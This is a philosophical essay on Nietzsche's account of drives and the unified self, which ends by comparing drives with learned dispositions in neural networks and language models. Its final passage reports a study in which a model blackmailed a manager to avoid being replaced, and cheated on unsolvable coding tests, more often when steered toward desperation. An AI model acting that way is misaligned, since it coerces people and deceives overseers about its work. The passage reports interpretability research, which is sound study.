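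Nietzsche gives grounds for thinking that unity is a relation among the drives, or at least that reflective thought depends on drives much more than people suppose. Riccardi told Marshall that the viewpoint people identify with their reflective self is simply the viewpoint of whichever drives are dominant. If so, the professor's shame would come from another drive, perhaps one toward fairness, and the harmony Katsafanas describes would be between some of her drives and others.

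Katsafanas would then have to explain why disapproval matters more than other kinds of opposition between drives. When a smoker condemns his craving, his disapproval counts against his unity in smoking. When he refuses a cigarette, his craving opposes the refusal just as persistently, but he may still count as unified in refusing, because a craving isn't a judgment. If a drive lies behind both the disapproval and the craving, the main difference is that the drive behind the disapproval is expressed in a judgment. Nietzsche thinks words capture only the cruder states of mind, so he has little reason to give that drive special authority.

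Even so, Katsafanas's question remains a good one. As long as the professor is unaware of her resentment, her drive toward fairness has nothing to object to. Anyone who listed her drives and their present strengths could miss how much their peaceful arrangement depends on her ignorance. Defenders of the predominance model could allow for this by treating self-knowledge as one of the changes in circumstances that a well-ordered set of drives should survive. (They needn't decide whether conscious thought has effects of its own, since they can ask only what would happen if she found out.)

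### Does self-knowledge reveal division or cause it?

A fanatic seems to meet Katsafanas's condition too easily. If he is told that he joined his cause out of loneliness, he may reply that loneliness led him to the truth. Katsafanas describes fanatics as unable or unwilling to adjust their commitments in light of critical reflection. An unwilling fanatic, who avoids thinking about his motives because he would lose his faith if he did, fails the condition, since it concerns what would happen if he learned about them. But a fanatic who is unable to adjust, because no discovery could move him, meets it even if he represses half of his drives.

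Alfano raises a similar problem about someone who looks into his own motives and cheerfully affirms whatever he finds. Katsafanas answers with the will to power. He thinks willing always involves seeking and overcoming resistance, so a person can't genuinely affirm actions that don't involve this. This excludes one kind of lazy self-approval, but by a standard unrelated to whether approval is stable. It also fails to exclude the fanatic, who usually meets plenty of resistance and enjoys fighting it.

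In *The Fanatic and the Last Man* (2022), Katsafanas considers what follows if Nietzsche is right that critical reflection undermines people's values. People seem to have two options: they can reflect, which weakens their values and produces the last man, or they can shield some of their values from reflection, which produces the fanatic. This makes Katsafanas's condition for unity harder to apply, because if reflection tends to weaken any commitment, a person who would stop approving of his work after learning about his motives may not have been divided before.

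Nietzsche's notes make the problem worse. Creasy cites one from 1887 in which Nietzsche says that morality destroys "higher natures" because it makes the conflict within them conscious. In another note from that year, he says that mediocre people thrive because they don't feel the conflict among their drives. Creasy infers that becoming aware of a conflict tends to intensify it. If so, a person who becomes divided on learning about her drives may not have been divided before. Katsafanas can reply that by unity he means the ability to withstand this awareness without becoming divided. That ability is a reasonable thing to want in a person, but someone could lack it and still be undivided now, and Nietzsche often seems to be describing divisions that already exist.

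Socrates is a good test of Katsafanas's condition for unity. In *Twilight of the Idols*, Nietzsche retells the story of a visitor, skilled at reading faces, who told Socrates that he was full of terrible appetites. Socrates agreed, but said that he had mastered them all. So he apparently knew a good deal about the appetites his reasoning was directed against, and still approved of his life. This suggests that he met the condition, yet Nietzsche treats him as a model of decadence.

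Nietzsche then asks whether Socrates finally understood that fighting the instincts with reason was itself a form of decadence, and connects this with Socrates's wish to die. If Socrates did understand this and turned against his own way of life, his approval of it didn't survive fuller knowledge, and Katsafanas gets the result he needs. But Nietzsche leaves the question open, and nobody has the evidence to answer it. Creasy can reach the same verdict without knowing what Socrates thought at the end, because for her it is enough that he repressed his appetites. Katsafanas can still point out that *Ecce Homo* describes Socrates's conflict as one of rationality against instinct, which sounds like a conflict between reflection and drives. Creasy avoids that conclusion by treating Socrates's rationality as a drive to knowledge.

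### More than the sum of the drives

R. Lanier Anderson, in *What Is a Nietzschean Self?* (2012), holds instead that drives and affects make up the self, but that the self is something beyond their sum. In one sense this is easy to accept. A melody is more than a collection of notes, because the same notes in another order would be a different melody. Defenders of the predominance model could say the same about a person. Harris, in *Nietzsche on the Soul as a Political Structure*, argues that the unity of the self arises from, and is nothing other than, a coherent organization of drives.

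Anderson's claim is more controversial if the self can also do things that none of its drives can do alone, such as take an attitude toward one of them. This would help with a complaint Harris mentions, that there is a "lack of fit" between Nietzsche's theory, in which the self is only an organization of drives, and his account of human agency, which often seems to need something more. For instance, when Nietzsche says that people can tend their drives as a gardener tends plants, he seems to assume that something other than the drives does the tending. A self made of drives but not identical with any of them could do it, and that self wouldn't have to be an indivisible soul.

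It is hard to say what holds such a self together. If it exists only when a person's drives are well ordered, Anderson's view is close to the predominance model. If it also exists when their drives conflict, being a self requires less than the unity Goethe had, and we still need an account of that unity. Separate accounts of selfhood and unity are acceptable. A person tormented by conflicting drives is presumably one person in some sense, since otherwise it would be hard to say who is tormented.

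### A life with nothing left over

Alexander Nehamas, in *Nietzsche: Life as Literature* (1985), thinks people achieve unity by making all their features fit together, as the features of a literary character do. In a well-made novel, a habit mentioned in an early chapter matters later, and the character would be a different person without it. Many features and events of a person's life seem unconnected, and on Nehamas's reading, the person becomes a self by organizing them into a whole in which nothing is merely accidental.

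This kind of unity includes much more than drives, and later events can change how an earlier episode fits into it. Suppose a woman leaves medical school at twenty and for years regards her time there as a failure. At forty, she writes a novel about doctors that she couldn't have written without that experience. The novel doesn't change what her drives were at twenty, so on the predominance model it doesn't change how unified she was then. For Nehamas, though, her time at medical school is now part of her life's unity, though it wasn't before.

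The comparison also has a weakness, because a novelist can make a character coherent by leaving out whatever doesn't fit. A person who tries to be his own author has an incentive to deceive himself. He may tell a story in which his first marriage prepared him for his second, while he is still angry about how the first one ended. Nehamas can answer that this story doesn't unify the man's life, because it leaves out his anger. But then it matters whether the story is true, and people are badly placed to judge that if they know as little about their motives as Nietzsche thinks. Katsafanas's test would help here, since a story the man would give up after learning more about his motives is a poor basis for unity.

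### Wholeness in action

In *Nietzschean Wholeness*, Zamosc thinks most commentators are wrong to look for wholeness inside the mind. He notes that in section 290 of *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche says the point of giving style to one's character is to be satisfied with oneself, and doesn't say that this makes anyone whole. A person might be satisfied with a divided mind if he could use the division to spur later efforts. Zamosc relies instead on the *Untimely Meditations* (1873–76), four early essays in which Nietzsche constantly talks about unity and wholeness.

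In these essays, Nietzsche defines culture as a unity of artistic style in everything a people does. He fears that modern people have split into an inside and an outside, which he also calls content and form. On Zamosc's reading, a person's content is his capacity to direct his own life, and his form is what he does. A person is whole when his actions express that capacity and help create a culture in which others can use theirs. Nietzsche calls this goal the production of genius, in oneself and in everyone.

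A person starts toward this goal when his conscience tells him that what he now does and wants is not really himself. He admires people who are already free, and through them he gets an idea of what he could become. Besides self-contempt and admiration, he needs to struggle against the habits, laws and institutions that keep people from becoming free. Nietzsche's example in 1876 was Wagner, who was trying to reunite language and music. Nietzsche thought their separation had confused people about their own feelings and kept them from finding their true selves.

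Zamosc compares this ideal to Kant's ethics. People already think of themselves as the free originators of their actions, and he takes Nietzsche to say that they have a duty to make this true by how they act. He grants that inner harmony may often result, but denies that wholeness consists in it. Someone whose drives conflict could be whole if he founded a school that taught people to think for themselves, while a hermit whose drives are in harmony would not be whole if he did nothing for anyone's freedom. Zamosc also says that people who serve this goal in different ways can't really be in conflict, because their efforts converge on the same kind of culture. That seems too hopeful, since two people who want a free culture may still fight bitterly over what schools should teach.

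Zamosc admits that a reader could accept his account of the early essays and reject it for Nietzsche's later work, though he thinks we should assume continuity unless someone shows otherwise. The passage on Goethe in *Twilight* is evidence against continuity, because the wholeness Nietzsche praises there unites parts of a person's inner life. The later criticism of Wagner is mixed evidence. In *The Case of Wagner*, Nietzsche complains that in decadent structures the whole is no longer alive, which fits Zamosc's emphasis on culture and outward form. But in the same section he speaks of a disintegration of the will, which fits Creasy's emphasis on the drives.

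### The accounts compared

| Account | What unity relates | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Predominance model (Richardson, Gemes, Creasy) | A ruling drive, or set of drives, and the drives it organizes | Drives that go their own way, fight, or survive under repression |
| Katsafanas | A person's reflective approval of an action and the motives that produced it | Learning about those motives and no longer approving |
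| Anderson | The drives and affects that make up a self, and the self as something beyond their sum | Drives and affects that no longer form one self |
| Nehamas | All of a person's features, as in a literary character | Features or events that don't fit with the others |
| Zamosc | A person's capacity for freedom and what he does in the world | Actions that don't express this freedom or work toward a free culture |

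## Who orders the drives if no self stands above them?

In section 290 of *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche praises people who give style to their characters by surveying their strengths and weaknesses and fitting them into an artistic plan. In the second essay of the *Genealogy*, he praises the "sovereign individual", who can make a promise and keep it despite accidents and temptations. Both kinds of person seem to be in charge of their drives. But in section 109 of *Daybreak*, Nietzsche writes that when a person fights one of his drives, his intellect is only the blind instrument of a rival drive. If so, it is hard to see who draws up the artistic plan or keeps the promise.

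The "lack of fit" complaint that Harris mentions comes from Gardner. Sahaj and Vandenabeele explain in *Nietzsche and the Limitations of the Transcendental Reading* that Gardner thinks the sovereign individual must believe in the "I" that makes the promise, which he can't do while regarding it as a fiction. Gardner resolves this by separating what causes a thought from what the thought presupposes. A drive may cause me to think "I want a drink", but the thought is about me, not the drive. Sahaj and Vandenabeele agree that people can't act as agents without an "I", but they read Nietzsche as doubting only how much influence it has.

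Gardner may well be right that nobody can promise without thinking of himself as an "I", but that doesn't show that the "I" puts a person's drives in order. In section 290 of *The Gay Science*, Nietzsche says that when the work on a character is finished, we can see that a single taste governed all of it, and that whether the taste was good or bad matters less than people think. A ruling drive could produce a taste like that, which makes it another candidate for what orders the drives.

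### Six ways to fight a drive

Nietzsche says in section 109 that he finds only six essentially different methods of fighting a drive, and his summary lists six.

| Method | What the person does | What checks the drive |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Stays away from occasions to gratify it, for longer and longer periods | Lack of exercise, which makes it wither |
| Regularity | Gratifies it only at fixed times | Habit, which gives him peace in between |
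| Excess | Indulges it without restraint | Disgust |
| Painful association | Connects gratifying it with a painful thought until the idea itself hurts | Imagination and memory, and then fear, shame or offended pride |
| Diversion | Takes up hard work or a new pleasure, or indulges other drives | Other activities and drives, which use up the energy |
| General weakening | Wears down his whole body and mind, as ascetics do | Exhaustion, which often ruins his reason too |

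The last column is partly an inference, because Nietzsche himself doesn't divide the work among parts of the mind. The intellect contributes most to painful association, which he calls an intellectual artifice. A man tempted to steal, for instance, pictures the contempt of the people he most respects. Excess needs the least thought, and Nietzsche warns that people who try it usually end up like a rider who rides his horse to death and breaks his own neck.

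Although most of these methods take some planning, Nietzsche says that we don't control whether we want to fight a drive, which method we choose or whether it works. He attributes the wish to fight to a rival drive, which may be a drive to rest, the fear of disgrace, or love.

Yet Nietzsche ends the section by saying that the intellect will have to "take sides" in the struggle, which is odd if the intellect is blind. *The Dawn of Day*, J. M. Kennedy's older translation of *Daybreak*, has only "take part", but the German, *Partei nehmen*, supports "take sides". Taking sides needn't involve a free choice, though, since a lawyer, for example, takes the side of whoever hires him.

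### Does deciding do anything?

Brian Leiter takes the remark about the blind instrument at face value. On his reading, what a person does depends on "type-facts", facts about the person's body or unconscious drives and affects. Suppose a smoker decides to quit, and quits. Leiter thinks the same unconscious facts produced both the experience of deciding and the quitting, and that the experience didn't cause the quitting. In section 124 of *Daybreak*, Nietzsche compares people who say "I will" to a man who steps outside at sunrise and says he wills the sun to rise.

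Leiter originally held that for Nietzsche no conscious state has effects of its own. Katsafanas objected in 2005, and Leiter (2010) repeats an earlier concession that consciousness as such must have effects. But in *Nietzsche's Philosophy of Action*, Leiter (2009) still maintains that the experience of willing doesn't cause the action that follows it. He also considers a weaker reading, on which decisions cause actions but only because drives cause the decisions, and on both readings the type-facts determine what the person does.

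A person's drives can't be completely fixed, since Nietzsche thinks that chance feeds some and starves others. Leiter could answer that a person's type fixes which drives he has but not how strong they are. But then the person's type alone doesn't determine whether he quits smoking.

Katsafanas (2014), in *Nietzsche and Kant on the Will*, gives reflection a larger role. He starts from the Kantian view that a person who reflects on his motives suspends their influence and can then choose freely among them. Nietzsche rejects this, and Katsafanas uses jealousy to illustrate why, saying that Othello's trouble isn't that he reflects too little. A man who is jealous over Sarah and asks himself whether he has good reason to be will remember that she came home late and hung up the phone rather quickly, and he will conclude that he has. His jealousy is affecting the reflection he hopes will test it.

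Katsafanas agrees with section 109 up to this point, but he thinks a decision adds a motive to those already present, even if only a slight one. Suppose, to use my own numbers, that one drive has a strength of 5 and its rival has 5.5. A decision that adds 1 to the weaker side changes what the person does. If the strengths are 4 and 6, the same decision doesn't change the outcome, though the person may resist for an hour before drinking. Katsafanas calls this the vector model. On the Kantian alternative, which he calls the triggering model, no desire can move a person until he consents to it.

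Reflection can do more by changing what a drive leads to. Nietzsche says in section 38 of *Daybreak* that the same drive feels like cowardice where custom condemns it and like humility where Christianity praises it. Katsafanas describes a man who is ashamed of his sexual desire because he believes that sex is sinful. If he loses his faith, the shame gradually fades. Nietzsche found this hard himself. He wanted to stop being moved by pity, but he wrote to a friend in 1880 that his whole philosophy tottered after an hour's sympathetic conversation with strangers.

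Katsafanas also imagines two people with identical motives who pity someone in distress. One comes to see his pity as attractive and helps, while the other comes to see it as a weakness and walks on. Something must explain this difference in interpretation, and if it was their upbringing, Leiter could say that causes outside their control had determined the outcome before either of them reflected. Katsafanas can accept this, because he thinks Nietzsche was a determinist. He claims only that each person's interpretation was one of the causes of what he did.

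Leiter has a better objection in his review of *The Nietzschean Self* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. An interpretation we are conscious of may affect our motives even if our being conscious of it makes no difference. Katsafanas himself says that drives interpret things unconsciously, so the religious man's belief that sex is sinful might have made him ashamed even if he had never put it into words. Katsafanas replies that interpretations involve concepts and that for Nietzsche any state involving concepts is conscious. Leiter denies the second claim, citing section 268 of *Beyond Good and Evil*, where Nietzsche describes concepts as image-signs for groups of sensations and words as sounds that stand for concepts.

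Riccardi also thinks that conscious deliberation doesn't cause actions, but he limits the claim to thinking in words. He gave Marshall the example of someone who is tired but gets another coffee because he has promised to comment on a colleague's draft. On Riccardi's account, an acquired disposition to keep promises causes the action. The person says "I decided to" because the "I" represents whichever drives are dominant. When he acts against his better judgment, he disowns the action from the standpoint of a different drive, and there is no neutral self to judge between the drives.

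Riccardi follows Nietzsche's conjecture that thinking in words evolved for the sake of communication. But it could hardly have done so unless it affected what people said to each other, and saying something is an action. Promising is a clear case, since a colleague who has been promised comments expects them because of what he heard. Riccardi could answer that unconscious processes also produce speech, but then he would need another account of what thinking in words contributes.

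### How people became able to promise

Richardson answers that freedom is a capacity that selection and custom have built up. Katsafanas quotes him as saying that a person who promises must be able to "insert a pause" before acting on his drives and consult his commitments in the meantime. Nietzsche describes how societies trained people to do this, often with cruel punishments that made them remember what they had agreed to. Richardson also calls agency "a kind of drive itself". On this view, the ability to pause competes with a person's other dispositions rather than standing above them.

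In *Nietzsche's New Darwinism*, Richardson adds that people can become freer by learning what their values were selected for. Someone who discovers that his horror of idleness mainly served other people's purposes may decide to keep it or try to lose it. This account explains how freedom could come in degrees and gives history a larger role than Leiter does, but it doesn't explain what makes a person use the pause well. If jealousy influences reflection, a longer pause may only give the jealous man time to find more evidence.

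Katsafanas and Leiter disagree about whether keeping a promise takes reflection at all. Katsafanas says that if a strong will were just one desire beating another, every animal would have one. A hungry bird, for example, will leave food alone if it also sees a cat. But Nietzsche, he says, thinks that few people have a strong will. Leiter replies that Nietzsche calls the whole process the breeding of an animal, and that good training can make some animals, including some people, better at sticking to a course. Leiter is right that training could explain how people keep promises, but it is harder to see how anyone could make one without thinking about the future in words.

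In *Feeling, Not Freedom*, Miyasaki (2016) denies that the sovereign individual is free in any important sense. Nietzsche says that custom made people calculable and alike. Miyasaki argues that such a process couldn't produce someone who is "like only to himself", and only seems to have done so. The sovereign individual has a desire that outlasts its competitors, and the resistance this desire meets gives him a strong feeling of freedom. Miyasaki says that such a person is in practice less free than the animals he descends from.

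This goes too far. A promise rules out some actions, but a reliable man can also borrow money on his word or join a long expedition. Miyasaki's reading does fit Nietzsche's language of breeding, and it explains why so much of the passage is about the sovereign individual's pride.

Nietzsche's advice can make sense even if Leiter or Miyasaki is right. Reading a book is an experience, and experiences feed drives. Reading section 290 may strengthen someone's weak taste for order and lead him to begin rearranging his life, without a self above the drives having to receive the advice and pass it on.

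### What psychologists have found

Leiter and Knobe (2008) argue in *The Case for Nietzschean Moral Psychology* that modern research supports Nietzsche. They cite evidence that people inherit much of their character, that upbringing has weak effects, and that people are often wrong about their own motives.

Much of the evidence about inheritance comes from twins. Identical twins share virtually all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary among people. Suppose that scores on a personality test correlate at 0.50 for identical twins and 0.25 for fraternal twins. Researchers estimate heritability by doubling the difference, which gives 2 × (0.50 − 0.25) = 0.50. Genes would account for half of the differences among people in their scores. Subtracting heritability from the identical twins' correlation gives the effect of growing up in the same home, which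 is 0.50 − 0.50 = 0. The remaining half comes from experiences that the twins don't share and from measurement error.

Real results are often close to this. In 1990, Bouchard and colleagues reported average personality correlations of 0.50 for 44 pairs of identical twins raised apart and 0.49 for 217 pairs raised together. In a 2015 review, Polderman and colleagues combined twin studies of nearly 18,000 traits of all kinds from 2,748 publications. On average, genes accounted for 49 percent of the differences and the shared home for 17 percent.

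The main finding has held up, but the figure depends on the method. Vukasović and Bratko, also in 2015, put the heritability of personality at 47 percent in twin studies but only 22 percent in family and adoption studies. Upbringing seems to matter more for some kinds of conduct than for personality in general. When Rhee and Waldman combined 51 twin and adoption studies of antisocial behavior in 2002, the shared home accounted for 16 percent of the differences.

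These studies are evidence against the view that parents can mold a child's character at will. They give less support to the claim that type-facts determine what a person does, because heritability measures differences within a population and doesn't show that a trait is fixed. Height, for example, is highly heritable, but average height rose in many countries as people ate better.

In a classic 1977 experiment on motives, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. Newell and Shanks argued in 2014 that this doesn't show much, because shoppers who looked from left to right may have preferred whichever pair they examined last. Position would then have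 affected them only indirectly, and what they said about quality wouldn't have been simply false.

A later experiment is more convincing. In 2005, Johansson and colleagues had 120 people choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. The participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and often explained why they had preferred a face they had in fact rejected. But Petitmengin and colleagues reported in 2013 that people noticed about 80 percent of the swaps if an interviewer first helped them recall in detail how they had chosen. So people may be poor at introspection partly because they seldom do it carefully.

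Leiter's *Nietzsche's Theory of the Will* (2007) also relies on the neuroscientist Benjamin Libet and the psychologist Daniel Wegner. Libet asked people to move a hand whenever they liked and to note on a clock when they first felt the urge. Their brain activity began to build up about 550 milliseconds before the movement, but they reported feeling the urge only about 200 milliseconds before it. This seemed to show that the brain had decided first. But in 2012, Schurger and colleagues showed that random fluctuations in brain activity could produce the same average build-up without any early decision. Wegner's experiments showed that people can feel they intended something that another person caused, but it doesn't follow that intentions never cause actions.

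In 2006, Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests in which some people planned when, where and how they would pursue a goal, and found that planning had a medium to large effect on whether they achieved it. This is hard to reconcile with the view that decisions do nothing, though Leiter could say that the plan would have worked as well if no one had been conscious of it.

Telech and Leiter, in *Nietzsche and Moral Psychology*, suggest that a "strength-model" can explain self-control without free will. In the best-known such model, Roy Baumeister's, self-control draws on a limited supply that runs down with use. But when 23 laboratories tested this model on 2,141 people in 2016, they found almost no effect. That result doesn't count against Nietzsche's simpler claim that some people have stronger wills than others.

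### Can a person tell that he is unified?

If people misjudge even why they chose a pair of stockings, they will find it much harder to judge how all their drives fit together. Mollison argues that introspection can't confirm that a person has the kind of unity Nietzsche admires. In a note from 1884, Nietzsche says the highest human being would have the greatest number of drives, each as strong as he could endure, with one drive as master. But Nietzsche also thinks people can hardly name even their cruder drives, so they can't count them or compare their strengths.

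The order among the drives is even harder to observe. Nietzsche thinks people have inherited a tendency to see themselves as unified, so we should expect them to feel unified whether or not they are. Someone may feel this way because he has told himself a neat story about his life, or because he has identified with his ruling drive and mistaken its consistency for harmony among all his drives. Mollison points out that Socrates would surely have said his appetites served his love of truth, although Nietzsche thought Socrates' reason tyrannized over them. Inner tension doesn't settle whether someone is unified either, because it may come from repressed drives or from the productive rivalry that Nietzsche admired.

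Mollison also thinks the habit of examining one's drives is usually a bad sign. Nietzsche says that people learned from morality to search their motives for guilt, which helped to weaken and repress their drives. People absorbed in a great task, by contrast, forget themselves. In *Ecce Homo*, Nietzsche says that becoming what you are requires not having the slightest idea what you are. He describes an organizing idea that grows below consciousness and develops the abilities it will need before the person knows what they are for. Mollison concludes that unity is largely a by-product of outward activity, and that we should judge it by what people do.

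What people do can also mislead us about whether they are unified. Socrates and Wagner accomplished a great deal, but on Creasy's reading neither was unified. Mollison leaves open how we should infer people's psychology from their actions. It would help to also look at what they do when they are exhausted or their work fails, since repression is more likely to lapse then.

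## Do trained networks contain anything like drives?

An artificial neural network is a program that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a picture or a passage of text, into an output. Researchers can read and change every number inside it, whereas they can't directly inspect a person's drives. Nietzsche's drives don't require a self above them, and on most definitions they don't have to be conscious, so it makes sense to ask whether training could produce something like them in a machine.

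### How training strengthens a response

A new network has random weights and behaves randomly. In reinforcement learning, its developers choose a rule that rewards some results of its actions, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the rewarded actions more likely.

Suppose a network must turn left or right in a maze. It gives each turn a score of 0, so each has a probability of 50 percent. It turns right and earns a reward of 10. In the simplest method, the algorithm multiplies the reward by a small learning rate, say 0.1, and by the probability of the other turn, 0.5. It adds the result, 0.5, to the score for right and subtracts it from the score for left. The scores now differ by 1, and the probability of turning right is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 percent. A second right turn with the same reward raises it to 82 percent. If the network had instead turned left and earned no reward, the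 scores would not have changed.

In a real network the algorithm can't set these scores directly. The scores depend on weights that also respond to walls, colors and positions, and the algorithm strengthens whichever weights helped produce the right turn. If there was cheese on the right, the network may become more likely to head for cheese, to turn right, or both. After many rewards it contains learned heuristics, which are rules of response that training built in because they tended to earn reward or reduce error. Language models are first trained to reduce their error in predicting the next word of texts that people wrote. The algorithm makes the word that actually came next more probable. Developers then train the models further, partly with rewards, to answer as a helpful assistant.

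The 10 points determine how the network's weights change, but they needn't appear in its input, so the network can learn to head for cheese without heading for points. Similarly, the sex drive exists because of reproduction but doesn't aim at it.

### Shard theory

The proposal closest to Nietzsche's is a theory of human values that two AI researchers, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner, published in 2022. In their main example, a baby drinks juice, and the sugar triggers a reward in his brain. The reward strengthens whatever led to it, such as reaching for the pouch in front of him. Later he learns to turn toward a pouch at the edge of his vision, and then to make plans for getting juice that he can't see. Pope and Turner call the result a juice shard. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active only in certain contexts. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary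 from the research center where Turner worked, gives the example of a friend's smile, which is rewarding and so strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to tell a joke. In time, a friendship shard forms.

Pope and Turner say that shards active at the same time "bid" for plans. They mean only that an active juice shard makes the child more likely to adopt plans that he expects to lead to juice. Riccardi would probably count such a shard as a virtuous homunculus.

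The podcast AXRP (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, describes shard theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. How well the theory applies to machines depends on how similar the two processes are. Even in people, the theory has some trouble explaining sudden changes. Someone who reads about slaughterhouses one evening may give up meat the next morning, though nobody has ever rewarded him for refusing it. Pope and Turner could answer that an older shard, perhaps for kindness to animals, led to the decision, much as Nietzsche would look for the drive behind it.

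Nobody seems to have compared shards with Nietzsche's drives in print, so the comparison here is a new one.

Both drives and shards come from a process that keeps what has worked. But for Richardson, drives come mainly from selection among people's ancestors, while a shard forms within one life. On his view, the baby's inherited disposition to drink would be the drive, and the juice pouch would be one of the signs that guide it. A network usually has no ancestors, so its training has to serve as both evolution and upbringing.

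Drives and shards differ more in their aims. A drive, in Katsafanas's sense, keeps its aim while its objects change. The juice shard is tied to juice, and in a house without juice it may have nothing to bid for. It could extend to lemonade, since learned responses often spread to similar things. The friendship shard is more like a drive, because any number of people can be its object.

Shards can direct attention. If looking toward the kitchen counter has often led to juice, reward will have strengthened the looking along with the reaching. But the definition of a shard doesn't require affect. Though the child no doubt enjoys juice, a shard could make him reach for the pouch without making it look any better to him.

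Drives can also become active without a stimulus, whereas a shard becomes active only in certain contexts. The context may be internal, such as thirst, but then the thirst keeps coming back, and the shard only responds to it.

Whether a shard is a drive depends on the definition. Schacht would accept it as one because it is a firm and specific disposition. If learning counts as selection, it fits Richardson's 2004 definition fairly well, because it reaches one result by different routes. By Katsafanas's definition, it is a drive only if it also works through affect and keeps returning.

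### How little selection needs

In *Artificial Id* (September 2026), Shkolnikov used selection to produce a disposition in a simulated system far too simple to have feelings. A body moves around a dish containing food, steered by a controller with only twenty adjustable numbers. Each controller has a limited lifetime, which runs out twenty times more slowly near food. When a controller's lifetime ends, a slightly altered copy of one that is still alive takes over the body. No controller receives a reward or an instruction to find food, but those that stay near food last longer and leave more copies.

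In one version, the body also had a rough, outdated guide to the food's position. The body's time near food rose from about 3 percent at the start to between 68 and 86 percent. Shkolnikov then reversed left and right in the food sensor. Controllers that could no longer change steered away from the food, while a population that was still changing acquired the new mapping.

Shkolnikov calls this adaptive drive. The disposition exists because of its result, but Richardson also requires drives to be plastic, and here most of the plasticity is in the population. The controller that steered away from food had no other way to reach it. In an easier version of the dish, selection favored a nearly constant backward push that needed no sensor. The push kept the body near food, but it was closer to a habit of scratching one's head than to hunger.

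### A network that heads for cheese and for a corner

The best early evidence about a trained network comes from *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), a project that Turner supervised. It studied a network with 3.5 million weights that Langosco and colleagues had trained on 100,000 mazes. In training, the network earned a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese, which always lay in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. Heading for cheese and heading for the top right therefore usually earned the same reward, so each reward strengthened both tendencies, as one meal might feed two arms of Nietzsche's polyp.

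Once the cheese could be anywhere, the network went to it in some mazes and ignored it in others, heading toward the corner instead. Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner divided at some square. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A statistical model that used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the dividing square, predicted the outcome correctly 82.4 percent of the time. The choice therefore depended partly on context, as one would expect from shard theory.

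One of those distances is the straight line from the dividing square to the cheese. It mattered even after accounting for the number of steps the network would have to walk. A network that only minimized steps would ignore the straight line, since a wall may block it. Nearby cheese seems to attract the network more because it looks close.

Mini and colleagues then examined the network's internal activity. About halfway through the network, this activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers. In eleven of these channels, high values marked where the cheese was. When the researchers replaced their values with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the dividing square changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes. Values from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed it in only 11 percent.

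They could also redirect the network by setting a single number in one channel to 5.5. The network then often went to the matching spot in the maze, although no cheese was there. This worked best for places near the usual path to the top right. In small mazes, the average probability of a step toward the chosen spot was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. Moving the real cheese worked even better, so other parts of the network must track cheese too.

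The two dispositions were also partly separable. Mini and colleagues recorded how the network's internal activity changed when cheese was present, then subtracted that difference while the network ran. The network mostly stopped going to the cheese. A similar change made it more likely to go to the corner, and both changes worked together without interfering. But adding the cheese difference didn't make the network pursue the cheese more strongly, so the method doesn't simply turn a drive up or down. Subtracting the difference often seems just to have kept the network from detecting the cheese.

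This also suggests that the network's tendency to head for cheese is not a drive in Katsafanas's sense. A drive should seek a substitute when its object is missing, but with the cheese gone the network simply continues toward the top right. Its tendency to head for the corner is slightly more like hunger, since it persists without any particular object to trigger it. Neither tendency grows with deprivation, however, because each step depends only on the current picture of the maze, not on how long the network has gone without cheese.

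### Traits and emotions in language models

Language models are much larger, and recent work has found directions in their internal activity that match human traits and emotions. A model's activity at any moment is a long list of numbers. If researchers average these numbers over many cheerful answers and subtract the average over other answers, the difference is a direction for cheerfulness. They can then measure how far the model's activity points in that direction. They can also steer the model by adding some of the direction to its activity and seeing what changes.

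In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) adapted a method Chen and colleagues had used for character traits. They told three models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and asked 240 questions designed to reveal differences in character. In every model, the main difference among the roles was how much they resembled the helpful assistant that developers train the model to be. The models' normal behavior was close to one end of this scale. In a parallel analysis of 240 traits, conscientious, methodical and calm were at one end, and flippant, mercurial and bitter were at the other.

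A direction for bitterness shows that a model can write as a bitter person would, not that it is disposed to be bitter. Models return to the assistant's character when nobody asks for anything else, which is better evidence of a lasting disposition. When Lu and colleagues steered models slightly away from that character, they more readily took on other identities completely, and stronger steering often made them sound mystical or theatrical.

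*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, bears more directly on Katsafanas's definition. The researchers had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories whose characters each felt one of 171 emotions, and extracted a direction for each emotion from the model's internal activations on those stories. They then asked the model to choose between the two activities in every possible pairing of 64, and ranked the activities with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated the direction for "blissful" tended to rank high, and those that activated the direction for "hostile" tended to rank low.

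They next steered the model toward an emotion while it processed the words naming an activity. "Blissful" raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with another would then win about 77 percent with "blissful" and 15 percent with "hostile". The activity itself was the same each time, rather as the daughter-in-law stays the same in Murdoch's example while her mother-in-law comes to see her differently.

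Emotions also affected misconduct. In one test, an early version of the model played an office assistant that learned from company emails that a manager was about to replace it and was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the manager in 22 percent of trials. A small push toward "desperate" raised this to 72 percent, and the same push toward "calm" lowered it to zero. A small push toward anger also increased blackmail, but a large one led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which gave up its leverage.

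In another test, the model had to write programs to pass tests that no honest solution could pass. As Sofroniew and colleagues increased "desperate", the rate of cheating rose from about 5 to about 70 percent. In one example, the model cheated without writing anything that sounded desperate, which roughly parallels Nietzsche's claim that conscious deliberation doesn't accurately reflect the drives.

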